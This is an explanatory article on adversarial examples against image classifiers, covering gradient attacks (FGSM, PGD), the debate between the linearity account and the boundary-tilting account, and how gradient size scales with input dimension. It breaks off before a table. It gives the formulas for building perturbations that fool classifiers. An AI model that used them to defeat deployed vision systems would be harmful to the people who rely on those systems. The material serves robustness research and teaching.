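# Gradient-aligned adversarial subspaces: counting the independent directions in which a neural network can be fooled, and the linearity explanation of adversarial examples

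## Adversarial examples and the gradient of the loss

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known cases are photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took pictures that the image classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly and altered them until it labelled every one an ostrich. They had to magnify the changes tenfold to make them visible in print.

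Most researchers either look for input changes that fool a model or try to train models that resist them. Fewer measure how many independent changes to a particular input would work. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) does this with the gradient-aligned adversarial subspace (GAAS) method, which counts how many mutually perpendicular changes of a given size fool the model. The method relies on the gradient of the model's loss, which is explained next.

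Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace them to linear spam filters, which spammers could get past by misspelling suspicious words or adding innocent ones. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) moved to gradients in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. They followed the gradient of a classifier's score to disguise malicious PDF files, and a linear detector missed nearly all of them after 5 to 10 keywords were added. They also altered a handwritten "3" so that a linear model took it for a "7", though it looked little like one. The nonlinear models they attacked were PDF detectors, although Biggio and Roli later described the digits as the first adversarial examples on such data against nonlinear algorithms. Szegedy and colleagues reported the same weakness in deep networks later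 in 2013.

Neural networks are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a standard network that labels 94.78% of small test photographs correctly, but 0% when an attacker can shift each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Models trained to resist attack do much better, but their accuracy still drops substantially. On the same photographs, the most robust model compiled in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) falls from 93.6% to 75.28%. On larger photographs, a leading model in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) falls from 79.7% to 62.3% under a shift half as large.

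### Images as points, and the loss

A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so d = 784. Images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the usual size is 224 by 224 pixels in colour, so d = 150,528. Researchers commonly scale every value to between 0 and 1.

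An image x is a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. A perturbation r is also a list of d numbers, and adding it to the image moves the point to x + r. The classifier assigns each point a probability for every class and outputs the most probable class. This divides the space into regions, one or more for each label. The decision boundary is the surface between regions, where the top two classes tie. The boundary distance ρ is the distance from x to the nearest point that the model classifies differently.

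Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest r for which the model gives x + r a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they used an approximate optimiser. The length of any successful perturbation it returns is an upper bound on ρ.

The loss J(x, y) is easier to work with than the predicted label because it changes smoothly as x changes, while the label stays constant and then jumps. The loss measures how badly the model does on input x when the correct label is y. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed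 and changes x to raise the loss.

A high loss is not the same as a wrong label, which matters for any method that relies on the loss. With ten classes, a loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) means that the right label has more than half of the probability, so the network predicts it. If the loss is above ln 10 (about 2.30), the right label has less than a tenth of the probability, so some other class must have more and the prediction is wrong. Between these values, the prediction depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other nine classes.

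### Limits on the size of a change

Without a limit on r the whole subject would be trivial, since anyone can turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat by replacing it. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, build into their definition the condition that the altered input must still resemble a valid one to a human. That is hard to compute, so researchers put a budget ε on the size of r instead, and size needs a norm, a rule for turning a list of numbers into one length. Two norms dominate:

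- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, ‖r‖2 = √(r₁² + … + r_d²).
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, ‖r‖∞ = max |r_i|.

Limits on the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms allow different changes to an image. Brightening all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 is a change with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning a single black pixel fully white is a change with both norms equal to 1. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 therefore allows only the first change, while an ℓ2 limit of 1 allows only the second.

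A budget in one norm must therefore be converted before it can be compared with a budget in the other. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that if every pixel changes by about ε∞, the ℓ2 norm of the change is about ε∞√d. For CIFAR-10, the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. The common ℓ2 budget on the same images is 0.5, so robustness figures under the two budgets are not comparable. Bunzel treats the ℓ2 budget as the weaker threat because it restricts the attacker much more.

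### The best single step

The loss gradient g is the list of d derivatives of the loss, one for each input value. The entry g_i is the rate at which the loss rises as input value i increases. The gradient is quick to compute, because backpropagation, the procedure used to train the network, also gives g in one backward pass. The attacker needs access to the model's weights or to a substitute model.

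For a small perturbation the gradient predicts the new loss:

J(x + r) ≈ J(x) + g·r

Here g·r is the dot product, g₁r₁ + … + g_d r_d. This first-order approximation replaces the loss near x with a linear function. It becomes exact only as the perturbation shrinks to zero, as *How Local Is Local Enough* (2026) sets out for image encoders. For a perturbation of realistic size, the neglected terms could in principle be larger than the linear term.

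Under the approximation, an attacker with budget ε chooses r to maximize g·r, and this problem has an exact solution for both norms.

Under the ℓ2 norm, write the dot product as ‖g‖2 ‖r‖2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The length of r can be at most ε and the cosine at most 1. The best step therefore uses the whole budget and points straight along the gradient:

r = ε g / ‖g‖2, with a predicted gain of ε‖g‖2

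Under the ℓ∞ norm, each r_i may take any value between −ε and ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can treat the pixels one at a time. The term g_i r_i is largest when r_i has the same sign as g_i and the full size ε, and it then equals ε|g_i|. Adding up over all pixels:

r = ε sign(g), with a predicted gain of ε‖g‖1

where ‖g‖1 is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. A pixel with a tiny derivative moves just as far as one with a large derivative, because under this norm moving it costs nothing extra.

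For an input with two values, let g = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1. The ℓ2 step is (0.06, −0.08), with a predicted gain of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The ℓ∞ step is (0.1, −0.1), with a predicted gain of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. The ℓ∞ gain is larger partly because the step is longer, with a Euclidean length of about 0.14 instead of 0.1.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove more generally that a budget of ε in one norm gives a gain of ε times the size of the gradient in the dual norm, which is ℓ2 for ℓ2 and ℓ1 for ℓ∞. They also explain that adversarial changes do much more than random ones because an adversarial step matches the sign of every entry of g, so all the contributions add, whereas those of a random perturbation mostly cancel. If all the entries of g had the same size, a step of ε in every pixel with matching signs would gain √d times as much as the typical effect of the same step with random signs. That factor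 is 28 for an MNIST digit and about 388 for an ImageNet photograph. Szegedy and colleagues saw a similar contrast on MNIST, where random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable but left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial distortions about one sixteenth as large reduced it to zero.

The ℓ∞ step is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and the version for ℓ2 and other norms is called the fast gradient method (FGM). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived FGSM by this same linearisation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and took its success as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. For some models, the sign step is exactly the worst allowed change. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, depends on the image only through one weighted sum of its pixels, so the step that moves this sum furthest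 towards the wrong class raises the loss most, however curved the loss is. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary test digits, and 99% after a sign step of 0.25.

A deep network's gradient changes from point to point, so a single long step can overshoot or drift off course. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many short steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving the point back to the nearest allowed position whenever it leaves the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients can be. FGSM is often weak by comparison, and Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) advise against relying on it in their lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*.

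In adversarial training, the developer defends a model against these attacks by computing adversarial examples during training and teaching the model to label them correctly. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM on MNIST, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

An adversarial example transfers when it is computed on one model and also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues observed this even between networks trained on separate halves of the data. Transfer lets an attacker fool a model without access to its weights.

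### One successful direction, or many

Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and for which no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. Each input counts as either robust or not, and one successful perturbation is enough to show that it is not. A failed search does not prove that an input is robust, because a better search might have succeeded, so Salvatore and colleagues call measured robust accuracy an upper bound on the true figure.

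The 2013 PDF experiments contained an early case of what researchers now call gradient masking, where the local gradient fails to point to adversarial examples that exist nearby. Biggio and colleagues found that neural-network detectors seemed to resist the attack far better than linear ones because the search stalled in flat regions where the gradient was close to zero. When they added a term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files, many more malicious files evaded detection.

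The extent of the adversarial region around an input can be measured by counting mutually orthogonal perturbations that cross the decision boundary. Counting every perturbation that works would give infinity, because if r crosses the boundary with a little to spare, so does every slight variation on r. Two vectors are orthogonal, or perpendicular, when their dot product is zero, so a step along one makes no progress along the other. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so the count is a whole number between 0 and d. Tramèr and colleagues wanted this number because the more dimensions the adversarial region has, the more likely it is that the regions of two different models overlap, which lets adversarial examples transfer between them.

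Several mutually perpendicular perturbations can fool a network at the same input, even though the loss has only one gradient there. A step perpendicular to the gradient does not increase the loss to first order, but the perturbations only have to be perpendicular to each other, so each can point partly along the gradient. In a two-dimensional example, the gradient points east and the decision boundary is a straight line running north to south, east of the input. Northeast and southeast are perpendicular, and a step of length ε in either direction moves about 0.71ε east. If the boundary is 0.6ε away, both steps cross it. If it is 0.9ε away, only steps within about 26 degrees of east cross it, and no two of those are perpendicular. An attack exists in both cases, so robust accuracy is the same.

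## The claim that networks are fooled because they are too linear

In the example above, the northeast and southeast steps both succeed because the decision boundary is straight. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that trained networks behave almost linearly, and that this is the main reason small changes fool them.

Their argument reversed the earlier view. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial inputs are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet dense, like the rational numbers, so that nearly every test image has one close by. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with a classifier that is meant to tell positive numbers from negative ones, and that gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number picked at random is almost certainly irrational,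 so the classifier is almost always right, yet every number has errors arbitrarily close to it. Nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange rule in a network. The usual guess was that deep networks are extremely nonlinear, and perhaps too weakly regularised, meaning that training does too little to keep them simple.

### Many small changes add up

A linear classifier computes a score w·x, where x is the input and w is a list of d weights, and chooses the class by whether the score is above a threshold. The gradient of this score is w, so a sign step of size ε raises it by ε‖w‖₁, which equals εmd when the weights have average magnitude m. For a given m, the increase grows with the number of input values, even though no single value changes by more than ε.

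Suppose every weight is +1 or −1 and ε is 0.01. The score then shifts by 0.09 for an image with 9 values and by about 1,505 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values.

Whether a shift of 1,505 is large depends on the typical size of the score. Suppose that pixel values are centred on zero with a typical size of 0.3, and that their signs are unrelated to the signs of the weights. Most of the terms in w·x then cancel, and the score has a typical size of 0.3√d, which is 0.9 for the tiny image and about 116 for the photograph. The same change per pixel moves the tiny image's score by a tenth of its typical size and the photograph's score by 13 times its typical size. This contrast depends on the cancellation, which Tanay and Griffin dispute.

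Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside a picture. The model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even when everything else in the image is far stronger. They argued that a classifier has no good reason to change its answer over differences too small for the image format to record. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range.

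Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers build deep networks to be nearly linear because that makes them easier to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common building block, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs is therefore exactly linear within any region where the same units receive positive input. A network of maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions, is also linear within regions. Older sigmoid units follow an S-shaped curve, but engineers tune them to stay on its nearly straight middle part.

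Unlike a linear model, a network with a large enough hidden layer can in principle represent a function that separates the classes and stays constant around each training image. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore attributed adversarial examples to how people design and train networks rather than to a limit on what networks can represent.

### Three claims that people often run together

The argument involves three claims, and evidence for or against one of them often says little about the others:

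- Linearity is enough for vulnerability. A model can have adversarial examples without any nonlinearity at all.
- Linearity is the actual cause in trained networks. The networks that people use are vulnerable because they are nearly linear, and would be less vulnerable if they were not.
- A single gradient step finds the best attack. No other change within the budget raises the loss more.

A nearly linear network could be vulnerable for some other reason, such as a decision boundary that lies unusually close to the data. If the boundary is close enough, one step can fool even a strongly curved network. And many small steps can work better than one large step even when a network is vulnerable because it is nearly linear over short distances.

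### The experiments of 2014

The logistic regression that misread 99% of 3s and 7s after a sign step shows that linearity can be enough, at least for a step of 0.25. For deep networks the main evidence was the success of the fast gradient sign method. An ε of only 0.007 changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues also ran the attack on whole test sets:

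| Model | Data | ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| Ensemble of 12 maxout networks | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

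The researchers included the generative model and the ensemble to test alternatives to the linearity explanation, but neither gave much protection against adversarial examples. If networks fail because their training doesn't teach them what real digits look like, a model trained to represent the digits themselves should be harder to fool. The ensemble tested whether the failures come from the quirks of individual networks, which averaging twelve networks should cancel out.

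These error rates show that one gradient step is often enough to fool a network. They are weaker evidence that linearity is the cause, because a step succeeds whenever it ends beyond the decision boundary, even if the loss did not rise linearly along the way. They also do not show that one step is the best attack, since the experiments did not compare it with stronger ones.

The MNIST step was also long in the ℓ2 norm, where changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives a length of 7. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) reports a 4 and a 9 in the dataset that are only 2.83 apart in that norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, however, the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart, compared with 0.25 for the step. (Both distances leave out the 1s, many of which look like 7s.) The 2014 paper justified the step by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, so people can still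 read the altered digits easily.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested linearity more directly. They moved an image of a handwritten 4 back and forth along the sign direction and recorded the maxout network's ten class scores before the network converted them to probabilities. Each score changed with ε in conspicuously straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. If adversarial examples lay in rare, scattered pockets, the errors would have been brief. The plot covers only one image, one network and one direction, but it shows how the scores change, not just whether an attack succeeds.

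Training on random noise gave little protection, as the linear account predicts. A maxout network trained on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, and another trained on digits with uniform noise between −ε and ε misclassified 90.4%. Random pixel changes mostly cancel, so such training rarely includes the harmful ones.

The radial basis function (RBF) network was the main evidence that linearity is the cause. Its output depends on the distance between the input and a stored centre, so its confidence falls as the input moves away from that centre in any direction. It misclassified more than half of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test digits. Goodfellow and colleagues regarded this as a kind of immunity, because the low confidence indicates that the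 classification is unreliable.

They found a similar contrast with 10,000 images of pure random noise. They counted an error whenever a model gave some digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network erred on 98.35% of the images, softmax regression on 59.8% and the RBF network on none. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the data, which would explain the confident answers to meaningless images.

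However, the networks being compared differ in more than linearity. A shallow RBF network has little capacity and generalises poorly, which may explain its low confidence. The researchers also tried deeper RBF networks and other models with quadratic units. Every one that could resist the attack had a high error rate on its training data, so they had no model that was both accurate and strongly nonlinear.

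### Why different models make the same mistake

Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain transfer. Networks trained on different data often give the same wrong answer, whereas errors caused by extreme nonlinearity and overfitting should be unrelated. Goodfellow's group proposed that each network resembles the linear classifier that its training data would produce. Goodfellow later illustrated the idea with two logistic regressions trained on different subsets of 3s and 7s. The two learned similar weights, so they would have similar adversarial examples.

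To test this, they computed adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and gave them to a softmax regression and an RBF network. When softmax regression and the maxout network both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. Softmax regression, a linear model, thus predicted the deep network's mistakes much better than the nonlinear RBF network did.

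Even 54.3% is high, since two models would agree only about 11% of the time if wrong answers were spread evenly over the other nine digits. The RBF network also agreed with softmax regression 53.6% of the time, which Goodfellow and colleagues attributed to a strong linear component in the RBF network's behaviour. The data could also explain some of the agreement, since a 4 resembles a 9 more than a 0 for almost any classifier. The gap of 30 percentage points between the two models is therefore better evidence for the linear account than the 84.6% alone. The researchers concluded that linearity explains a significant share of the common mistakes, but not all of them.

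### Broad regions instead of pockets

If the loss is nearly linear, a perturbation needs only a positive dot product with the gradient and enough length to fool the network, so adversarial examples should fill broad regions. Warde-Farley and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, examined this by drawing maps that colour each point by the class the network predicts there. The original image sits at the centre, the horizontal axis follows an adversarial direction, and the vertical axis follows a perpendicular one. People call these maps church window plots because they look like stained glass, according to *DeepAdversaries* (2021), which applies the technique to galaxy classifiers.

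The maps typically have a wide area of wrong predictions on one side, bounded by a nearly straight edge. Moving along the perpendicular axis changes the prediction little. In a guest lecture at Berkeley, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, Goodfellow (2016) showed these maps beside others drawn along random directions, under the caption "Adversarial examples are not noise".

The maps are strong evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets. They are also consistent with a nearly linear network, but a gently curving boundary would look much the same over a short distance. A two-dimensional map shows at most two dimensions of the adversarial region. Tramèr and colleagues took it as known that adversarial examples form a dense space of at least two dimensions, and used GAAS to look for more.

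### The boundary-tilting objection

Tanay and Griffin agreed that some linear classifiers are vulnerable, but denied that linearity and a large number of inputs explain why. They pointed out that the ordinary score w·x can grow with d just as the adversarial shift does. If each pixel value in the calculation above has the same sign as its weight, the terms add up instead of cancelling, and the score is 0.3d, which is 2.7 for the tiny image and about 45,000 for the photograph. The adversarial shifts of 0.09 and 1,505 are each one thirtieth of the corresponding score, so the larger image is no easier to attack.

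They tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies d by 51. On each version they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) to tell 3s from 7s. An SVM is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits required a change of ℓ2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is typically about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

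This result refutes the idea that more input values always make a classifier more vulnerable. But enlarging an image mostly repeats what neighbouring pixels already contain, so the difference between the classes is bound to grow along with the attack. The result therefore does not settle what happens when the extra values carry new information. How gradients grow with input size in deep networks is a separate question.

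Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise on the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half and to give every pixel on the right the same weight. If that weight is 1, black images score 0, white images score 5,000 and the boundary lies at 2,500. Changing every pixel by 0.1 shifts the score by 500, a fifth of the distance to the boundary. To reach the boundary, the attacker has to turn the right half grey, and a person would also place that image between the two classes.

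The example shows that linearity and thousands of inputs do not guarantee vulnerability. It is consistent with the weaker claim that a linear model can be vulnerable, which the logistic regression had already demonstrated. Goodfellow and colleagues made the weaker claim when they wrote that a linear model "can have adversarial examples" with enough inputs, but they also made the stronger claim that linear behaviour in high dimensions is "sufficient to cause" them.

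Another objection was that attacks on linear digit classifiers look nothing like attacks on deep networks. The changes to MNIST digits are plainly visible and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas the changes that fool GoogLeNet are imperceptible and look like fine-grained noise. Tanay and Griffin concluded that a simple model's vulnerability to visible changes does little to explain why invisible ones fool a sophisticated model.

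#### A tilted boundary in two dimensions

Their own explanation is that the decision boundary can lie very close to the data without causing errors on ordinary inputs. Suppose each input has two values. The first is −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The second always stays within 0.01 of zero. The obvious boundary is the vertical line where the first value is zero, and inputs lie about 1 away from it.

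Now tilt this line by 85 degrees about the origin, so that it runs almost parallel to the horizontal axis. The score becomes

0.087x₁ + 0.996x₂

For the input (−1, 0.01), the score is about −0.077, which is still negative, so the label is still right. All the other data are still labelled correctly too. But the distance from (−1, 0) to the boundary has fallen from 1 to 0.087. The shortest path to the boundary changes the first value by only 0.008 and the second by 0.087. An attacker can therefore change the label while barely changing the value that distinguishes the classes, by moving the input nearly nine times as far along the second axis as any real data go.

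Both boundaries are straight and classify the data without error, but one is more than 11 times as far from the data as the other. In an image with thousands of dimensions, random noise rarely points in the one direction that leads to the tilted boundary, so a classifier with that boundary can still withstand noise.

Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt against the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class whose average image is closer. They called the angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors the deviation angle. It is 0 degrees for the vertical line in the example and 85 degrees for the tilted one. They also defined the strength of adversarial examples by reflecting one class's average image i through the boundary to a mirror image m, and comparing m with i and with the other class's average j:

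strength = arctan(‖j − m‖ / ‖i − m‖)

The strength is high when the mirror image m is close to i and far from j. In the example, i is (−1, 0), j is (1, 0) and m is (−0.985, 0.174). The distance from m to j is 1.99 and the distance from m to i is 0.174, so the strength, which is the arctangent of their ratio, is 85 degrees. Tanay and Griffin proved that the strength equals the deviation angle whenever the boundary passes midway between the class averages.

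They also calculated that increasing the tilt can have little effect on accuracy. For normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other, increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels.

#### Why a boundary would tilt

Tanay and Griffin attributed strong tilting to overfitting, in which a classifier fits accidental details of its training data. They trained linear SVMs on the MNIST 3s and 7s with seven levels of regularisation, which here penalises large weights. The deviation angle was about 4 degrees with strong regularisation and about 83 degrees with weak regularisation. Weak regularisation also brought the training error close to zero and raised the error on new digits. It let the weights tilt towards directions in which the digits vary little, and smaller, noisier changes were enough to fool the classifier.

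In the black-and-white problem, replacing 5% of the images with pure noise had a similar effect. An SVM that tolerated some training errors deviated by about 3 degrees, while one that had to separate every training image deviated by about 87 degrees, and barely perceptible changes fooled it. A linear classifier can therefore have adversarial examples like those of deep networks, or none that matter, depending on how it is trained.

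They then conjectured that deep networks are vulnerable because of a nonlinear version of the same overfitting. This conjecture is less secure than the geometry, because overfitting to accidents of the training data does not easily explain why networks trained on separate data make the same mistakes. Goodfellow had contrasted overfitting with excessive linearity in the Berkeley lecture, and listed weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for overfitting, among the defences that had failed. Adversarial examples caused by tilting could still transfer between networks that tilt in the same directions, since the directions in which images vary little are a property of the data.

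Later work supports the geometry without relying on overfitting. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) analyses networks whose training data all lie in a linear subspace of the input space. Training never changes the part of the first-layer weights orthogonal to this subspace, so that part keeps its random initial values. Real images come close to this condition. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 dimensions account for 95% of the variance, and in CIFAR-10 it takes 216 of 3,072. Tanay and Griffin's SVMs, by contrast, never tilted in directions where the data did not vary at all, because overfitting requires some variation.

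*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) tests the direction of attacks on an artificial dataset of circles placed in spaces with up to 500 extra dimensions. Nearly all FGSM perturbations pointed within 20 degrees of the directions leading straight off the data. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would explain why the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more like recognisable images.

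### Linear networks that resist attack

If near-linearity were the cause of vulnerability, making a network more linear should make it easier to fool. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and Gowal, 2019) added a term to the training objective that penalizes nonlinearity in the loss near the training images. The resulting ImageNet model kept 47% accuracy under a strong attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, higher than the previous best.

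This is evidence against the simple version of the causal claim. A linear loss can be steep or shallow, and an attacker gains little from a shallow one. The result is compatible with the narrower claim that standard networks are vulnerable because their loss is both nearly linear and steep. Qin and colleagues also point out that a strongly curved loss can cause gradient masking.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes a likely case. For one adversarially trained ImageNet model, a search at the larger budgets found no adversarial direction aligned with the gradient at about 80% of the test points. The advantage of many-step attacks such as PGD shows that a single gradient step is not always the best attack and that curvature matters within the budget. Salvatore and colleagues count this advantage against the linear theory as a whole, but it does not show that curvature makes networks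 vulnerable in the first place, since one step already fools most standard networks.

Recent papers tend to state the theory more cautiously. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes adversarial vulnerability to local linearity, and cites experiments in which networks are linear only over short distances. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) accepts that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, but traces vulnerability to the particular directions in which a network is sensitive. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist.

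Some work still treats vulnerability as a measure of linearity. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), which concerns "unlearnable" data altered so that models trained on it learn little of use, uses a network's loss of accuracy under FGSM as a proxy for how linear it is. The two boundaries in the worked example show why this is unreliable. With the vertical boundary, an FGSM step of 0.1 causes no errors, because it moves the first value only from −1 to −0.9. With the tilted boundary, the same step shifts the score by about 0.108, enough to misclassify every input. The loss of accuracy is 0 for the first classifier and 100% for the second, although both are exactly linear.

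## Why the gradient is large: input size, random weights and training

For a linear score with its boundary at zero, the distance from an input to the boundary is the size of the score divided by the length of the score's gradient. Tilting the boundary in the two-dimensional example left the gradient's length at 1 but made the score much smaller, so a much smaller change was enough to reach the boundary. A nearly linear network is therefore vulnerable only if its gradient is large compared with its score, and the random weights a network has before training already produce such a gradient.

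Most of the theory is about the gradient of the score, not the gradient of the loss. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss depends on the input only through the score, so the two gradients lie along the same line.

### A random linear score

Suppose an input has d values of typical size 1, and therefore a length of about √d. A linear score w·x has independent random weights with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Each of the d terms in the score has a variance of about 1/d. The terms are independent, so their variances add up, and the score has a variance and typical size of about 1. The squared weights also add up to about 1, so the gradient w has a length of about 1.

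The boundary is therefore about 1 away from an input of length √d, so the attacker has to change the input by about 1/√d of its length. This is 3.6% for an MNIST digit (d = 784) and 0.26% for an ImageNet photograph (d = 150,528). The score lies between −2 and 2 for about 95% of random choices of the weights, and in those cases a change twice as large is enough.

The calculation requires the signs of the weights to be unrelated to the input. Tanay and Griffin disputed this for trained classifiers, but it holds for random weights because they are drawn independently of the input. The variance of 1/d is also realistic, because engineers usually make the starting variance of a neuron's weights inversely proportional to its number of inputs, so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that smaller starting weights would reduce the gradient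 but also shrink the output signal so much that deep networks could not be trained.

### How gradients grow with input size

In Goodfellow's calculation, an attack shifts the score by εmd, which grows in proportion to d if the average weight size m stays fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this by showing that m falls as 1/√d under the usual weight initialization, so the shift grows only as √d.

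They proved that the same scaling holds for deep networks before training, under assumptions that standard practice roughly satisfies. They assumed that a ReLU follows every neuron and switches off half of them, regardless of the weights. They also assumed that the weights have mean 0 and a variance of 2 divided by the neuron's number of inputs, where the 2 compensates for the neurons that are off. Finally, they assumed that weights in different layers are independent and that the weights of a single neuron are uncorrelated.

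Each entry of the gradient then shrinks as 1/√d, so the gradient's ℓ2 norm does not depend on d, while its ℓ1 norm grows as √d. For a fixed change per pixel, the predicted rise in the loss grows as √d under either budget. This happens under the ℓ∞ budget because the ℓ1 norm grows, and under the ℓ2 budget because the same change per pixel makes a longer vector as d grows.

The proof adds up the contributions of all the paths from a pixel to the output. Wider layers create more paths but also have smaller weights, and the two effects cancel exactly, so the size of the gradient does not depend on the shape of the network. The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional networks but not residual networks, whose shortcut connections violate its assumption about the weights.

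Training makes the weights depend on each other, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the prediction on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After training, the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Accuracy on unperturbed images stayed the same.

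This seems to contradict Tanay and Griffin, whose SVMs were no more vulnerable on enlarged MNIST digits. The weights probably explain the difference. An SVM's training penalises large weights, so when one pixel becomes N copies, the solution with the smallest penalty gives each copy 1/N of the original weight, which leaves the ℓ1 norm of the weights unchanged. A deep network starts with independent random weights on the copies, and ordinary training apparently does little to even them out.

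Adversarial training with PGD does more to reduce the dependence on image size. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues strengthened it, the dependence weakened and eventually disappeared, as if the network had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels. Accuracy began to fall at about the strength where the dependence disappeared.

They also found that during training, the average gradient shrank on the training images but grew on test images. The gap widened with √d. They suggest that away from the training images, networks tend to return to the gradients they had with random weights. If so, theorems about random networks may be relevant to trained ones.

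#### Photographs at four resolutions

A sharper photograph contains more information than one enlarged by copying pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, 2026) therefore reduced large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They used three datasets: photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes (VegSeed), photographs of food in 30 classes (Food-30), and synthetic images that the classifier must assign to one of ten image generators (ResynthDB). They trained four types of network on each dataset at each resolution, without a defence and with each of three defences, for a total of 192 networks.

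They attacked each network with many small gradient steps and recorded the smallest mean squared error that fooled it on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. This error is the average squared change per pixel value. As resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels, the error for the most robust network at each resolution fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and 23 on ResynthDB.

Converting the errors gives the typical change per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ℓ2 length of the whole perturbation:

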